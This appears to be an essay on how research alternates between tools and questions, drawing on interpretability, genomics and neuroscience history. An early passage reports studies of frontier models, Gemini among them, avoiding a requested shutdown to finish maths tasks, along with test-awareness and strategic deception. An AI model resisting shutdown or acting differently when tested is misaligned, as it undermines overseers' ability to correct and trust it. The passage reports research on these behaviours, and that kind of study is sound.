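The interpretability team at Google DeepMind now works roughly this way, although its questions come from AI safety. A project starts with a goal, called its "North Star", and uses a proxy task to stand in for it. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. Nanda gives two reasons for this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers fool themselves easily, and an objective task helps them notice when a finding is false. A finding can also be true but useless, so the task has to be connected to something that matters.

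The team still allows curiosity-driven projects, within limits. Researchers should choose a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, which usually rules out very small models. They explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If there isn't one, they may extend the period once before moving on. A correct and non-obvious prediction about how a model will respond to some change is enough, even if it has no practical use, as long as the behaviour matters for safety.

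The team also wants researchers to start with simple methods and build something more complicated only when those fail. The simple methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and using probes and steering vectors. The team's members admit that they, too, are drawn to fancy techniques.

Krakauer and colleagues would probably not accept all of this as understanding. The steering vector made Sonnet 4.5 behave as if nobody were testing it but didn't explain that behaviour, and they complain about the same kind of result in neuroscience. The DeepMind team doesn't mind, because it values explanations mainly as a means to safer models.

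*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown, is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues recommend, because it began with a careful analysis of the behaviour. The research group Palisade had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish their work, which might suggest a drive to survive. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. At the third problem, it learned that its next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted only an immediate request as compliance, and Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. That figure exaggerates its resistance, because the other responses included submitting its answers early or trying to save them.

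When the researchers told the model in advance that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they added a line giving the shutdown priority, and stayed at 100% when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have provoked any survival drive. Gemini also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown request came after it had finished the maths. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved the same way under the clarified instructions and in this last test. The researchers got the hypothesis of conflicting instructions from Gemini's written reasoning, but they tested it by changing the situation, so the conclusion holds even if a model's account of its own reasoning isn't fully honest.

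The result depends on the wording. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't always remove it, and when the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's prompts, they worked less well than DeepMind's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that the clarity of the instruction mattered. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though that is where developers put their standing instructions. The DeepMind team concludes that a setup this sensitive to wording can't provide much evidence for a survival drive, though it doesn't claim to have ruled one out.

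A commenter thought this missed what was worrying about the behaviour. On the commenter's view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths has reasoned that staying on helps it reach a goal, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. An explicit instruction can override that reasoning in one case, but nobody can write one for every case. One of the researchers replied that the model may only have been following its instructions when shutdown happened to get in the way, and that the data showed no sign of a general tendency to preserve itself. The simple method answered the team's question, but rewording a prompt won't settle how strong this kind of reasoning is or whether it grows with further training.

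### Breakthroughs and the marginal researcher

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the team's emphasis on a "theory of change", an account of how a piece of work will lead to the desired outcome. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Requiring their work to be useful within ten years would have made the problem worse. Ngo later clarified that he was more worried about other parts of AI safety than about pragmatic interpretability. One person replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

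The examples count against task-driven research more than question-driven research. Newton and Darwin had questions but no practical use for the answers. Krakauer and colleagues could accept Ngo's point without changing their position, but the DeepMind team can't.

The team concedes in its post that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and says its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But it thinks the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, should choose something more practical. Many researchers like curiosity-driven science best, so the team expects the field to do more of it than its value justifies. The team adds that AI may advance too quickly for projects that need decades.

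This defence depends on numbers that nobody has. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, and the DeepMind team admits that it can't easily tell how many people are really attempting complete reverse-engineering. Even a good count wouldn't be enough to judge the defence, because a popular line of research could still deserve more people if a few rare discoveries account for most of the value.

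Another worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises a model's explicit plans to lie, which might score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss every strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the North Star, to test their methods on different data, and to replace the proxy when it no longer fits. It raises the same concern about work it admires, an experiment in which teams searched for a fault that Anthropic had planted in a model. Some of them had access to the training data, which included obviously suspicious documents, so a clever text search could help a great deal in finding the fault.

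Such checks catch only the problems that researchers anticipate. Nobody can directly measure whether a proxy still tracks the North Star, because researchers wouldn't need a proxy if they could measure the goal itself. Tool-builders have the same difficulty. The DeepMind team tried to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activity more accurately, but that accuracy was also a proxy for usefulness, and a worse one.

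*The pragmatic interpretability trap* predicts a subtler failure, in which researchers intend to pursue both understanding and good scores but gradually prioritize the scores because they are easier to see. Lindsey's group at Anthropic guards against this to some extent by following its curiosity during a project and using objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful, but attributes this partly to good judgement about what to explore and doesn't expect most researchers to succeed with so few constraints.

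## The case that tools and questions take turns

Some scientists think good research in biology alternates between tools and questions. *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?* (Kell and Oliver, 2004) describes a cycle between ideas and data. In one half, a researcher starts with a hypothesis, works out what an experiment should show if the hypothesis is true, and runs the experiment. In the other, the researcher starts with data and looks for a general rule, so the hypothesis comes last.

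The step from data to rule is the less secure one. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have used a garden hose. A rule that fits the data is a guess, and the researcher tests it by returning to the first half of the cycle.

Oliver had helped sequence chromosome III of baker's yeast, the first chromosome ever sequenced. He had no hypothesis, and told audiences beforehand only that he expected to find the unexpected. The chromosome had about five times as many genes as classical genetics had found. Kell and Oliver suspect that geneticists missed the others because their experiments had yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a colony grew, while losing many of these genes changes a cell only by degree. Other biologists then tested hypotheses about what the sequence had revealed.

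Another of their examples fits the cycle less neatly. Around 1950 Erwin Chargaff measured the four bases in DNA and found about as much guanine as cytosine, and about as much adenine as thymine. He thought this might be meaningless, but it later helped Watson and Crick find the double helix. Kell and Oliver count it as an advance made without a hypothesis, which they define as a specific claim with a testable prediction. They are right by that definition, but Chargaff did have a question. He wanted to know how DNA differs between species, and his data later helped answer a different question, about DNA's structure.

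### Experiments without a hypothesis

Philosophers call this kind of work exploratory experimentation. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, applied the term to experiments that no specific theory directs, and found them typical of periods when scientists lack even the concepts to describe what they see. Steinle's main case is the research that followed Ørsted's 1820 discovery that electricity and magnetism interact. According to Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, exploratory experimenters vary one condition after another and look for "if-then" rules. They often have to revise their concepts before they can state a rule, and they try to strip the apparatus down to what the effect requires. The method doesn't guarantee agreement, since Ampère and Faraday developed incompatible theories from the 1820s research.

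Richard Burian described similar work in biology. From the late 1930s, Jean Brachet tracked when and where nucleic acids appeared in cells and which changes followed. In *On microRNA and the Need for Exploratory Experimentation in Post-Genomic Molecular Biology*, Burian (2008) uses the example of microRNAs, short molecules that help to control genes, to argue that biologists still need this approach. Cells' control systems arose through the accidents of evolution, so biologists can't expect to deduce them from general principles.

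In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) makes the idea more precise by comparing two studies of yeast. In 1981 Lynna Hereford and colleagues studied histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They knew that cells make more histones before dividing, but not whether the cells had more histone mRNA, the working copy of the gene, or translated the same amount faster. They used a Northern blot, which measures one kind of mRNA at a time, and found that the amount of histone mRNA rose and fell sharply over the cell cycle.

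In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays to measure nearly all the mRNA in yeast cells at intervals through the cell cycle. A microarray is a glass slide with a grid of tiny spots, each of which picks up the mRNA from one gene. From about 400,000 measurements, they found roughly 800 genes whose activity varied with the cycle. Researchers had found about 100 in two decades of work with tools that measured fewer genes at a time.

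Spellman's group had no particular gene or mechanism in mind, but it knew that cells pass through fixed phases, that genes drive the changes, and that mRNA was worth measuring. Franklin calls this knowledge the theoretical background, and distinguishes it from a local theory about the particular objects under study, such as Hereford's ideas about histones. Spellman's experiment had only the background, whereas Steinle's physicists often lacked both. A success with microarrays is therefore weak evidence that exploration works in a field with little established theory.

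### Why memory researchers adopted psychiatry's tools

Theory can also matter after a tool exists. Colaço and Robins (2023), in *Why have “revolutionary” tools found purchase in memory science?*, separate a tool's development from its uptake, meaning adoption by researchers other than its makers. They accept Bickle's view that engineers can develop a tool without a theory of the system it will be used on. But they argue that we can't explain which field adopts the tool without looking at what researchers believe about that system.

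They find it puzzling that Bickle's best-known optogenetics experiments were about memory, since Karl Deisseroth, a practising psychiatrist, had wanted to find the causes of mental illness. The same thing happened with methods for making a brain transparent. Fats in the tissue scatter light, so microscopists used to cut brains into thin slices, which destroyed large networks of neurons. 3DISCO, published in 2012, and CLARITY, which came from Deisseroth's laboratory a year later, remove the fats and leave the structure in place. Their makers wanted to compare healthy and diseased organs, but memory researchers soon took up these methods too.

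Colaço and Robins use the standard model of memory to explain the first adoption. In that model, the brain encodes an experience, stores it as a physical trace called an engram, and later retrieves it. Researchers could interfere with encoding or retrieval but couldn't act on the engram directly. When an animal failed to remember, they couldn't easily tell whether the engram was gone or the animal just couldn't retrieve it. Optogenetics let them activate the engram, and they found it intact in some animals with amnesia. A scientist who thinks that memory exists mainly for imagining or predicting events, and that there are no separate stored memories to find, has less use for such an experiment.

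Transparent brains appealed to memory researchers for a different reason. Most of them think the brain stores memories in the connections between neurons. Since one memory may involve any number of neurons across several regions, they want to see large networks whole. A minority think molecules inside cells store memories, so they have less reason to look at long-range connections. Some of them have proposed searching for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, with a genome-wide association study, which compares people's genes with their scores on memory tests. Memory researchers rarely use that method to study storage.

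One could object that memory researchers were responding to facts about memory, so no theory was involved. Colaço and Robins reply that a widely held belief can still be refuted, and that the minority who reject this one have some evidence. Their case against a social explanation is less convincing. They see no clear overlap in personnel between the labs that introduced the tools and the labs that brought them to memory research, but Deisseroth is an author of the 2012 experiment that reactivated a fear memory, so collaboration may explain part of that adoption. It is also hard to generalise from two families of tools, both successful, in one field.

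### The gorilla in the data

If data and ideas take turns guiding research, a hypothesis might get in the way when the data should be the guide. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested this on students. They made up a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day, in separate files for men and women. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they could conclude from the data.

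Yanai and Lercher report that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio, and the raw counts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* are less dramatic. Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with a hypothesis (26%), and the p-value was 0.034. In the reanalysis, the results were about six times as likely if hypotheses hinder discovery as if they make no difference. Someone who started out undecided should now be about 86% confident that hypotheses hinder discovery, though the effect could still be large or tiny.

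Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody can look at data without some expectation, because even choosing a statistical method involves a guess about what matters. They compare it to fishing, which requires a net. They also think the gorilla is a poor stand-in for a discovery, because a new scientific fact isn't instantly recognisable the way a gorilla is, and this gorilla had nothing to do with health. Similarly, a meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing relevant to meteorology. The experimenters had also directed attention elsewhere, as a magician does.

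In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher answer that a hypothesis is an idea one sets out to test, and that their critics have stretched the word to cover almost any thought. They say the distraction was deliberate, because they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract. Finding the gorilla showed only that a student had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step with any dataset. They add an example from the career of Denis Noble, one of the critics. His colleagues had noticed an electrical current in the heart that behaved so oddly that they called it "funny", and trying to explain it led to a new mathematical model of heart rhythm.

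Yanai and Lercher are right about the word, and Franklin's distinction resolves most of that dispute, because an explorer can have a theoretical background without testing a hypothesis. But their experiment measured whether students plotted the data, which is quite different from discovery. It also gave one group three extra tasks, so those students may have missed the gorilla because they were busy. A third group with three tasks but no hypotheses would have shown whether this was the reason.

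### Dividing a budget

Kell and Oliver conclude that tool-driven and question-driven research complement each other and go best in repeated cycles. This is a good reply to the reviewers they were arguing against, who reject every project without a hypothesis. But nearly any history fits the cycle, since one can begin the story with the data or with the idea, as with Galileo's telescope. Kell and Oliver also suggest no proportions. Spending 10% or 90% of a budget on instruments would be equally consistent with the cycle, so a funder who accepts it still has to decide what to pay for next.

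Franklin comes closer to practical advice by asking which method finds causes most efficiently. Yeast has about 6,000 genes. When biologists knew of 100 that varied with the cell cycle, someone who picked genes at random could have expected about 60 failures for each success. Testing a gene with a Northern blot can take more than a day, so it made sense to follow a hypothesis. (The true odds of success were nearer one in eight, but nobody knew that.) A microarray measures all the genes together, so biologists no longer have to guess which ones to test.

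This suggests that researchers should explore when they have an instrument that covers much of the system and background theory that indicates what to measure, and should rely on hypotheses otherwise. Franklin expects that even with such instruments, researchers will need hypotheses again once the map is detailed enough. The argument is informal, and it concerns the use of existing instruments, so it doesn't show how much to spend on inventing new ones.

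Yanai and Lercher acknowledge that exploration also produces many false patterns. Someone who tested 6,000 genes at the usual 5% threshold would get about 300 positive results even if no gene had any effect. A funder who pays for a survey should therefore set money aside for the experiments that separate real patterns from false ones.

### Alternation in interpretability

Neural networks meet one of Franklin's conditions unusually well, because researchers can record every activation at once. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes advantage of this. The team starts with an interesting question, such as what a language model's "assistant" character consists of, or a puzzling behaviour, such as a model detecting that it is being tested. The researchers then try whatever tools they have, including dictionary features, probes, steering vectors, and prefills, in which they write the start of the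 model's answer and let it continue. They follow their curiosity until they think they understand what explains the behaviour or answers the question.

They usually wait until then to look for a practical task that the finding helps with, and they don't always find one. Lindsey finds such tasks of little help during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. So the researchers start with a question, find new questions as they use their tools, and leave the external test until last. This approach relies on a stock of ready-made tools, many built by other researchers. The team's record is encouraging, but nobody has compared it with what the same people would have found by working towards a task from the start.

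Franklin's other condition, a sound theoretical background, is harder to meet. Yeast biologists knew to measure genes, but interpretability researchers still disagree over whether to explain a network in terms of neurons, features, circuits or something larger. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating that choice as a hypothesis too. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the rest of the layer, without that neuron, still carries the same information.

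Each answer then leads to a further question. If a probe can read some information from a network, researchers still have to find out whether the network uses it. In people, brain scanners can detect the category of an object being viewed across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. If removing a component changes the output, researchers still have to work out what that component did. They should also ask how much each result depends on how it was measured.

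An experiment on mice shows how a new question can require a new use of an old tool. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

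The last step is to check what stays the same under other conditions, which may lead researchers to revisit their first choice. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders can produce different individual features that occupy much the same larger spaces, so the single feature may be the wrong unit. Researchers can take the questions in any order, and one study needn't answer them all. The paper reports no test of whether working this way leads to sounder conclusions, and its principles don't cover when to replace existing instruments with a new one.

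## The Human Genome Project and research without hypotheses

In the late 1980s, biologists argued over whether to read the whole human genome, about three billion chemical letters, or bases, of DNA, before anyone knew what most of them did. It was the largest survey their field had ever considered. Most critics thought the sequence would have some value, but they doubted that data collected without a hypothesis would justify the cost.

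### The proposal and its price

In March 1986 Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate who studied tumour viruses, wrote in *Science* that cancer research would go faster if geneticists sequenced the human genome. Tumour cells accumulate changes in their DNA, and Dulbecco wanted a standard sequence to compare them with. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of the history *The Gene Wars*, describes a meeting that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York where the idea came up. Walter Gilbert, who had helped invent one of the two main sequencing methods, stunned the audience by putting the price at $1 a base, or about $3 billion. The geneticist David Botstein said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. Botstein won applause by warning that the project would "indenture all of us, especially the young people".

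As a compromise, Gilbert suggested starting with the 1% of the genome whose function biologists knew, then moving to the next 10%, and only then to the rest, with equal resources for each stage.

Botstein and Sydney Brenner later sat on the committee that endorsed the project. Its report, the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), recommended spending $200 million a year, about 3% of the US government's spending on biological research, for 15 years. A skilled worker could sequence 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year and cost a laboratory about $100,000 a year, or $1 to $2 a base. Even at the faster rate, the genome would take 30,000 person-years.

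The committee therefore advised against starting with large-scale sequencing. It first wanted maps showing the order of genes and other landmarks along each chromosome, as well as pilot projects of about a million bases and grants for methods that would make the work five to ten times more efficient. Its budget assumed two successive fivefold improvements. The government largely kept to this order of work. The project officially began in October 1990, but BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reports that a pilot study of large-scale human sequencing began only in 1996, with $60 million over three years and a target of sequencing 3% of the genome in the first two.

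The committee also said it would accept at most one error in 1,000 bases. The stretches of DNA that code for parts of proteins average about 200 bases, so at that rate about one in five would contain an error. The committee thought this tolerable, partly because it believed that a person's two copies of each chromosome differ at about 1% of bases. The true figure is nearer 0.1%, so errors at the permitted rate would have been about as common as real differences. The project later adopted a limit of one error in 10,000 bases.

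### What the critics said

Less than 5% of the genome was thought to code for proteins, and many biologists called the rest junk. In *Yes: It Bureaucratizes, Politicizes Research*, Bernard Davis wrote that the obvious part to sequence was the one that could be linked to a function or a disease. Robert Weinberg, the cancer researcher, complained that geneticists would be "wading through a sea of drivel" to reach a few islands of information. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*, he expected the technical problems to be solved soon and foresaw difficulty in making sense of the data.

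The National Research Council's committee agreed that in 1988 it was cheaper to pick out the genes first. It expected this to change, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose one base in 20 is useful, reading a base costs p, and finding a useful base in advance costs s. Reading everything costs 20p for each useful base, while searching first costs p + s. The complete survey is cheaper when

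s > 19p

When sequencing costs $1 a base, the survey is cheaper only if finding each useful base costs more than $19. That threshold falls to 19 cents when sequencing costs one cent a base.

Sequencing the whole genome might also reveal functional sequences that nobody knew to look for. The committee cited a comparison of a 3,500-base regulatory region in two species of fruit fly. The region contained more than 50 short blocks that had stayed the same as the species evolved apart, which suggested that the blocks had a function even though they didn't code for protein.

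Critics also said that biologists couldn't use so many genes without knowing their functions. The committee conceded that most functions would remain unknown for decades, but argued that a catalogue would be useful anyway. For example, a scientist studying how calcium carries signals in cells could search it for every gene that resembled the genes for known calcium-binding proteins and then test each one. The committee also wanted the genomes of mice, flies, worms and yeast, because a gene's function is much easier to determine in those organisms.

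The disputes over money and training were harder to settle. In *The human genome project*, a protest letter from around 1990, Martin Rechsteiner calculated that $200 million a year would pay for 1,000 ordinary research grants to university laboratories. He argued that those laboratories would train scientists, while sequencing centres would train technicians. The committee answered that the project should get new money, not money taken from existing research. This doesn't fully answer his objection, since Congress could have spent new money on small laboratories too.

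Rechsteiner also had evidence that biologists could do without the sequence. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein had worked out how the body controls cholesterol without knowing where the relevant genes lay. Other researchers had found the genes for cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy with a rough map, the kind of project Rechsteiner supported. Knowing a gene's product also did not guarantee a treatment. Scientists had known the detailed structure of RAS, a protein involved in many cancers, for several years without developing a drug from it. He was right to be cautious about this, since US regulators did not approve a drug that acts directly on a RAS protein until 2021.

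### How biologists used the sequence

In 1991 Gilbert predicted a change in how biologists work. They had been identifying a gene first and then looking for its function by experiment. Once all the genes were in databases, Gilbert thought, biologists would start from a theoretical guess and then test it. Their laboratories would still be small and depend on individual insight.

Ratti and Stoeger, in *Large-Scale Biology*, find that this is roughly what happened. In their account, the genome project made it easier for laboratories to develop their own hypotheses, but the laboratories still had to choose which ones to pursue. To copy a stretch of DNA, for instance, researchers need primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to its ends. A primer that also attaches elsewhere will copy the wrong stretch. With the complete sequence, a researcher can use a computer to check for other matches instead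 of finding them by trial and error.

Scientists announced a draft of the human sequence in 2000 and the finished version in 2003, two years ahead of schedule. It contained about 20,000 genes, while the National Research Council's committee had expected as many as 100,000. The price of sequencing fell much further than the committee had planned for. Sequencing one person's genome cost as much as $100 million in 2001 and as little as $1,000 in 2016, according to Anya Plutynski's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*. Part of the drop came from the finished sequence, because laboratories can place short fragments of a new genome by matching them to it. Public programmes also created demand for faster machines, though nobody knows how much the price would have fallen without those programmes.

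By the end of the 1990s, cheaper data had already changed the argument about research without hypotheses. In a *Genome Research* editorial, *Hypothesis-Limited Research*, Laurie Goodman (1999) accepted that collecting data without a purpose used to be wasteful. But some kinds of data had become so cheap that collecting everything, including data nobody would ever use, might now be more efficient than having many laboratories repeat overlapping experiments. Goodman thought it was more wasteful to miss patterns by looking only for what one expects.

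### Guessing the genes for depression

Psychiatric genetics offers an unusually direct test of Goodman's claim, because researchers tried both approaches on the same problem. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene for a biological reason and compare its variants in people with and without a disorder. For depression, a natural candidate was the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into neurons, because many antidepressants act on the serotonin system. A genome-wide association study instead compares hundreds of thousands or millions of variants across the genome, without favouring any of them. To limit false positives, researchers usually accept a result only if its p-value is below 0.00000005, the ordinary 5% threshold divided by a million. These studies were hardly possible before the genome project, because they need a reference genome and a map of common variants.

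In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had most often proposed as influences on depression, each the subject of at least ten studies. They registered their analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They used several definitions of depression and also checked whether the variants mattered only in people who had experienced hardships such as childhood abuse. They found no clear evidence for any of the best-known variants, and the 18 genes as a group had no stronger link to depression than other genes.

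A genome-wide analysis by Howard and colleagues, also from 2019, found 102 variants associated with depression in data from about 800,000 people. Each had a very small effect. Many of the early studies had a few hundred participants, too few to detect effects that small, so most of their positive findings were probably false.

This is strong evidence for looking without a hypothesis in a field that has little idea which causes to expect, but it is not evidence against hypotheses in every field. Brown and Goldstein knew enough about how cells handle cholesterol to find the right protein, whereas the theories of depression were too weak to be much better than picking genes at random. The genome-wide studies also leave most of depression unexplained, since they find places in the genome associated with it but don't show how those places affect the brain.

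### Weinberg and Golub on cancer genomes

In 2010 Weinberg, who had once disputed the value of the human genome, called the project's successes indisputable in an opinion piece for *Nature*. He said that tens of thousands of research programmes had benefited. But he thought that sequencing tumour genomes was a poor investment, because it had found several new cancer genes but given few insights into how tumours develop. Each insight had been very expensive, although he expected the cost to fall. He asked whether it was worth closing 20 or 30 small projects to pay for one large one, and worried that young scientists could no longer get the money to start small laboratories.

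On the facing page, Todd Golub defended the surveys, arguing that they were taking cancer treatment in directions that traditional molecular biology could never have predicted. A blog post on the exchange, *The value of cancer genomics* (2010), accused Weinberg of undercounting the successes and objected in particular to his listing the gene IDH1 among the modest gains. IDH1 codes for an enzyme in a metabolic pathway that every biology student learns, but cancer researchers had mostly ignored it. When they sequenced large numbers of tumours, they found it mutated in 12% of samples of one brain cancer and 8% of one leukaemia. The mutated enzyme produces an unusual substance that seems to promote cancer.

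Later work on IDH1 supports Golub's position, because doctors now treat some leukaemias and brain tumours with drugs that block the mutated enzyme. But one success isn't enough to show that the surveys were better value than the small projects Weinberg wanted to protect. The blog's author favoured spending a sizeable share of cancer funding on genomics but admitted having no easy answer about how large that share should be.

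### Hypotheses inside the Cancer Genome Atlas

The largest American survey of this kind was the Cancer Genome Atlas. It began in 2006 with a $100 million pilot grant for three cancers, and by 2016 it had covered 33 cancers and more than 11,000 samples. Plutynski, who interviewed several of the scientists, argues that the project depended on hypotheses throughout, although both its defenders and its critics treated it as hypothesis-free.

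The project assumed that mutations are the main cause of cancer. It also assumed that a tumour contains a few driver mutations, which help its cells to grow and spread, among many passengers, which do nothing and are inherited when the cells divide. Researchers expected about five to eight drivers in each cancer. Because of these assumptions, the laboratories sequenced each tumour alongside healthy tissue from the same patient, and paid little attention to the tissue around the tumour, which also affects how it grows.

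As samples got larger, the lists of apparent drivers grew, although the researchers had expected the drivers to stand out more clearly. An analysis of 178 lung tumours flagged 450 genes, including genes for smell receptors. The gene for titin, a muscle protein, appeared in study after study because it is so long that random mutations hit it often.

This happened because the early tests assumed the same average mutation rate across the genome. Suppose a harmless gene mutates 1.5 times as often as the average. In 100 patients, the test might predict 4 mutations where the gene has 6. Random variation is about the square root of the expected number, here 2, so the excess could easily be chance. In 2,500 patients, the test predicts 100 mutations and the gene has 150. The excess is 50 and the random variation only 10, so the gene looks like a driver. A larger sample reduces random variation relative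 to the expected count, but it doesn't reduce the error from the assumed rate, so harmless genes like this one are more likely to be mistaken for drivers.

Researchers learned to correct for a gene's size and for differences in mutation rates between patients, cancers and parts of the genome. They had to sequence many tumours to measure those differences. By one later estimate, up to 40% of the findings in the original papers may have been false positives.

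Sequencing a leukaemia genome led to a similar change of mind. Timothy Ley's group found more than 500 mutations present in all of a patient's cancer cells, far too many for all of them to be driving the cancer. The likely explanation was that blood stem cells pick up harmless mutations at a steady rate throughout life. When one cell acquires a mutation that makes it grow, all its descendants carry the harmless ones too. If so, healthy stem cells should carry more mutations in older people, and Ley and colleagues confirmed in 2012 that they do.

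The Atlas provides some evidence that a survey can expose a bad hypothesis, provided that researchers distrust their own implausible results, such as a smell receptor on a list of cancer genes. It is poor evidence that data can replace hypotheses.

### The genes that nobody studied

Biologists mostly kept studying the same genes even after a complete list made it possible to study the ones they had overlooked. In 2011 Aled Edwards and colleagues reported in *Nature* that about three quarters of protein research still focused on the 10% of proteins that scientists had known before the genome was mapped. By then, genetic studies had linked many of the neglected proteins to disease.

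Edwards and colleagues thought the reason was largely a lack of tools. They looked at nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that switch genes on and off in response to hormones and other signals. Research was concentrated on the receptors for which chemists had made a good molecule to activate or block that receptor alone, and there was little research on the others. This pattern suggests that adding a gene to a list does little to attract researchers if they have no way to experiment on it. It doesn't prove that the tools came first, because chemists may have made molecules for the receptors that already seemed interesting.

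Thomas Stoeger and colleagues (2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what was known about similar genes in other organisms, predicted fairly well how many papers scientists had published on each human gene. Ratti and Stoeger later asked whether the Cancer Genome Atlas had changed which cancer genes researchers chose. They counted the papers on each known cancer gene up to 2008, when the Atlas published its first results, and again from 2009 to 2015. The two counts had a correlation of 0.88. Only 19% of the genes received their largest share of attention after 2010, while 61% had peaked before 2000. The clearest exceptions were IDH1 and its relative IDH2.

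Researchers may simply have found most of the important cancer genes already, in which case the Atlas could only confirm their choices. That explanation is less convincing for the genome as a whole. A consortium that disables mouse genes one at a time has found many that affect the animals' bodies but that no small laboratory has studied. The US National Institutes of Health now funds research specifically on neglected genes that might be good drug targets.

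### Would a catalogue of network features work as well?

The genome project probably worked as a survey for reasons that other surveys may not share. Its target was finite, so anyone could tell what fraction was done. A base is one of four letters, so laboratories could agree on an error rate and check it by sequencing a sample again. Agreeing on what a stretch of DNA does was harder, as the later ENCODE project showed. People's genomes are nearly identical, so one reference served every laboratory and remained useful. Because sequencing costs were falling, the government was right to improve the methods first and do most of the sequencing later.

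A catalogue of the features in a neural network would share only some of these advantages. It would have no fixed length, because researchers choose how many items a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains. Its error rate would be hard to define, since separately trained dictionaries can differ and nobody knows the correct set of features. It would also go out of date faster, because a new model has new weights, and researchers would have to start again unless they could match its features to those of the old one. It may do better on cost, because AI models can label the features.

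Sparse autoencoder features would also avoid part of the problem that Edwards and colleagues found with proteins. A biologist who picks a neglected receptor from a list may wait years for a molecule that acts on it. Each feature is already a direction in the network's activity, so a researcher can strengthen or suppress it the same day and see what changes.

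## The BRAIN Initiative: what a decade of paying for tools delivered

The US government launched the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in April 2013, ten years after geneticists finished the human genome. Unlike the genome project, it began without a fixed target or an existing method for reaching one. The neuroscientists behind it wanted to understand how brains produce thought and behaviour, and they planned to spend the first years mostly on better instruments. Their programme is probably the best evidence neuroscience has on whether funding tools first leads to understanding.

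### From an activity map to a ten-year plan

The idea came from six scientists, including Rafael Yuste, who proposed a "Brain Activity Map" in 2012. In *The brain activity map*, Yuste (2013) argues that a neural circuit's function emerges from the coordinated activity of many neurons. The group therefore wanted a full record of activity across complete circuits. In a recollection published by Columbia University (2018), Yuste describes a larger aim of both recording and controlling the neurons in circuits as big as an animal's whole brain. He was at home watching President Obama's address to Congress when he learned that the White House had adopted the idea, and he recognised some of the group's wording in the speech.

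The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a working group to turn this into a plan. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford led the group, which included Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics. Their report, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), set seven priorities. The first four were to identify the brain's cell types, map the connections between them, record many neurons at once, and change their activity to see what it causes. The fifth was theory and data analysis. The sixth was research on people, such as patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The seventh was to combine all of this to explain how neural activity produces thought and behaviour.

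The working group wanted the first five years, starting in fiscal year 2016, to focus mainly on technology, and the next five on using it to make discoveries. But it called the distinction between the phases "a matter of emphasis and opportunity". Scientific questions would motivate the early tools, and tool-building would continue in the later years.

Others have described the plan more simply. Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed* reported it as five years of technology followed by five of discovery. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018), a halfway review by three NIH leaders, opens with the claim that new tools have driven scientific revolutions, citing Freeman Dyson. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025) credits the first decade's success to a "technology-driven" approach. The working group,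 however, had written that the focus was "not on technology per se", so its plan was closer to the alternation that Kell and Oliver recommend than either its critics or its later defenders suggest.

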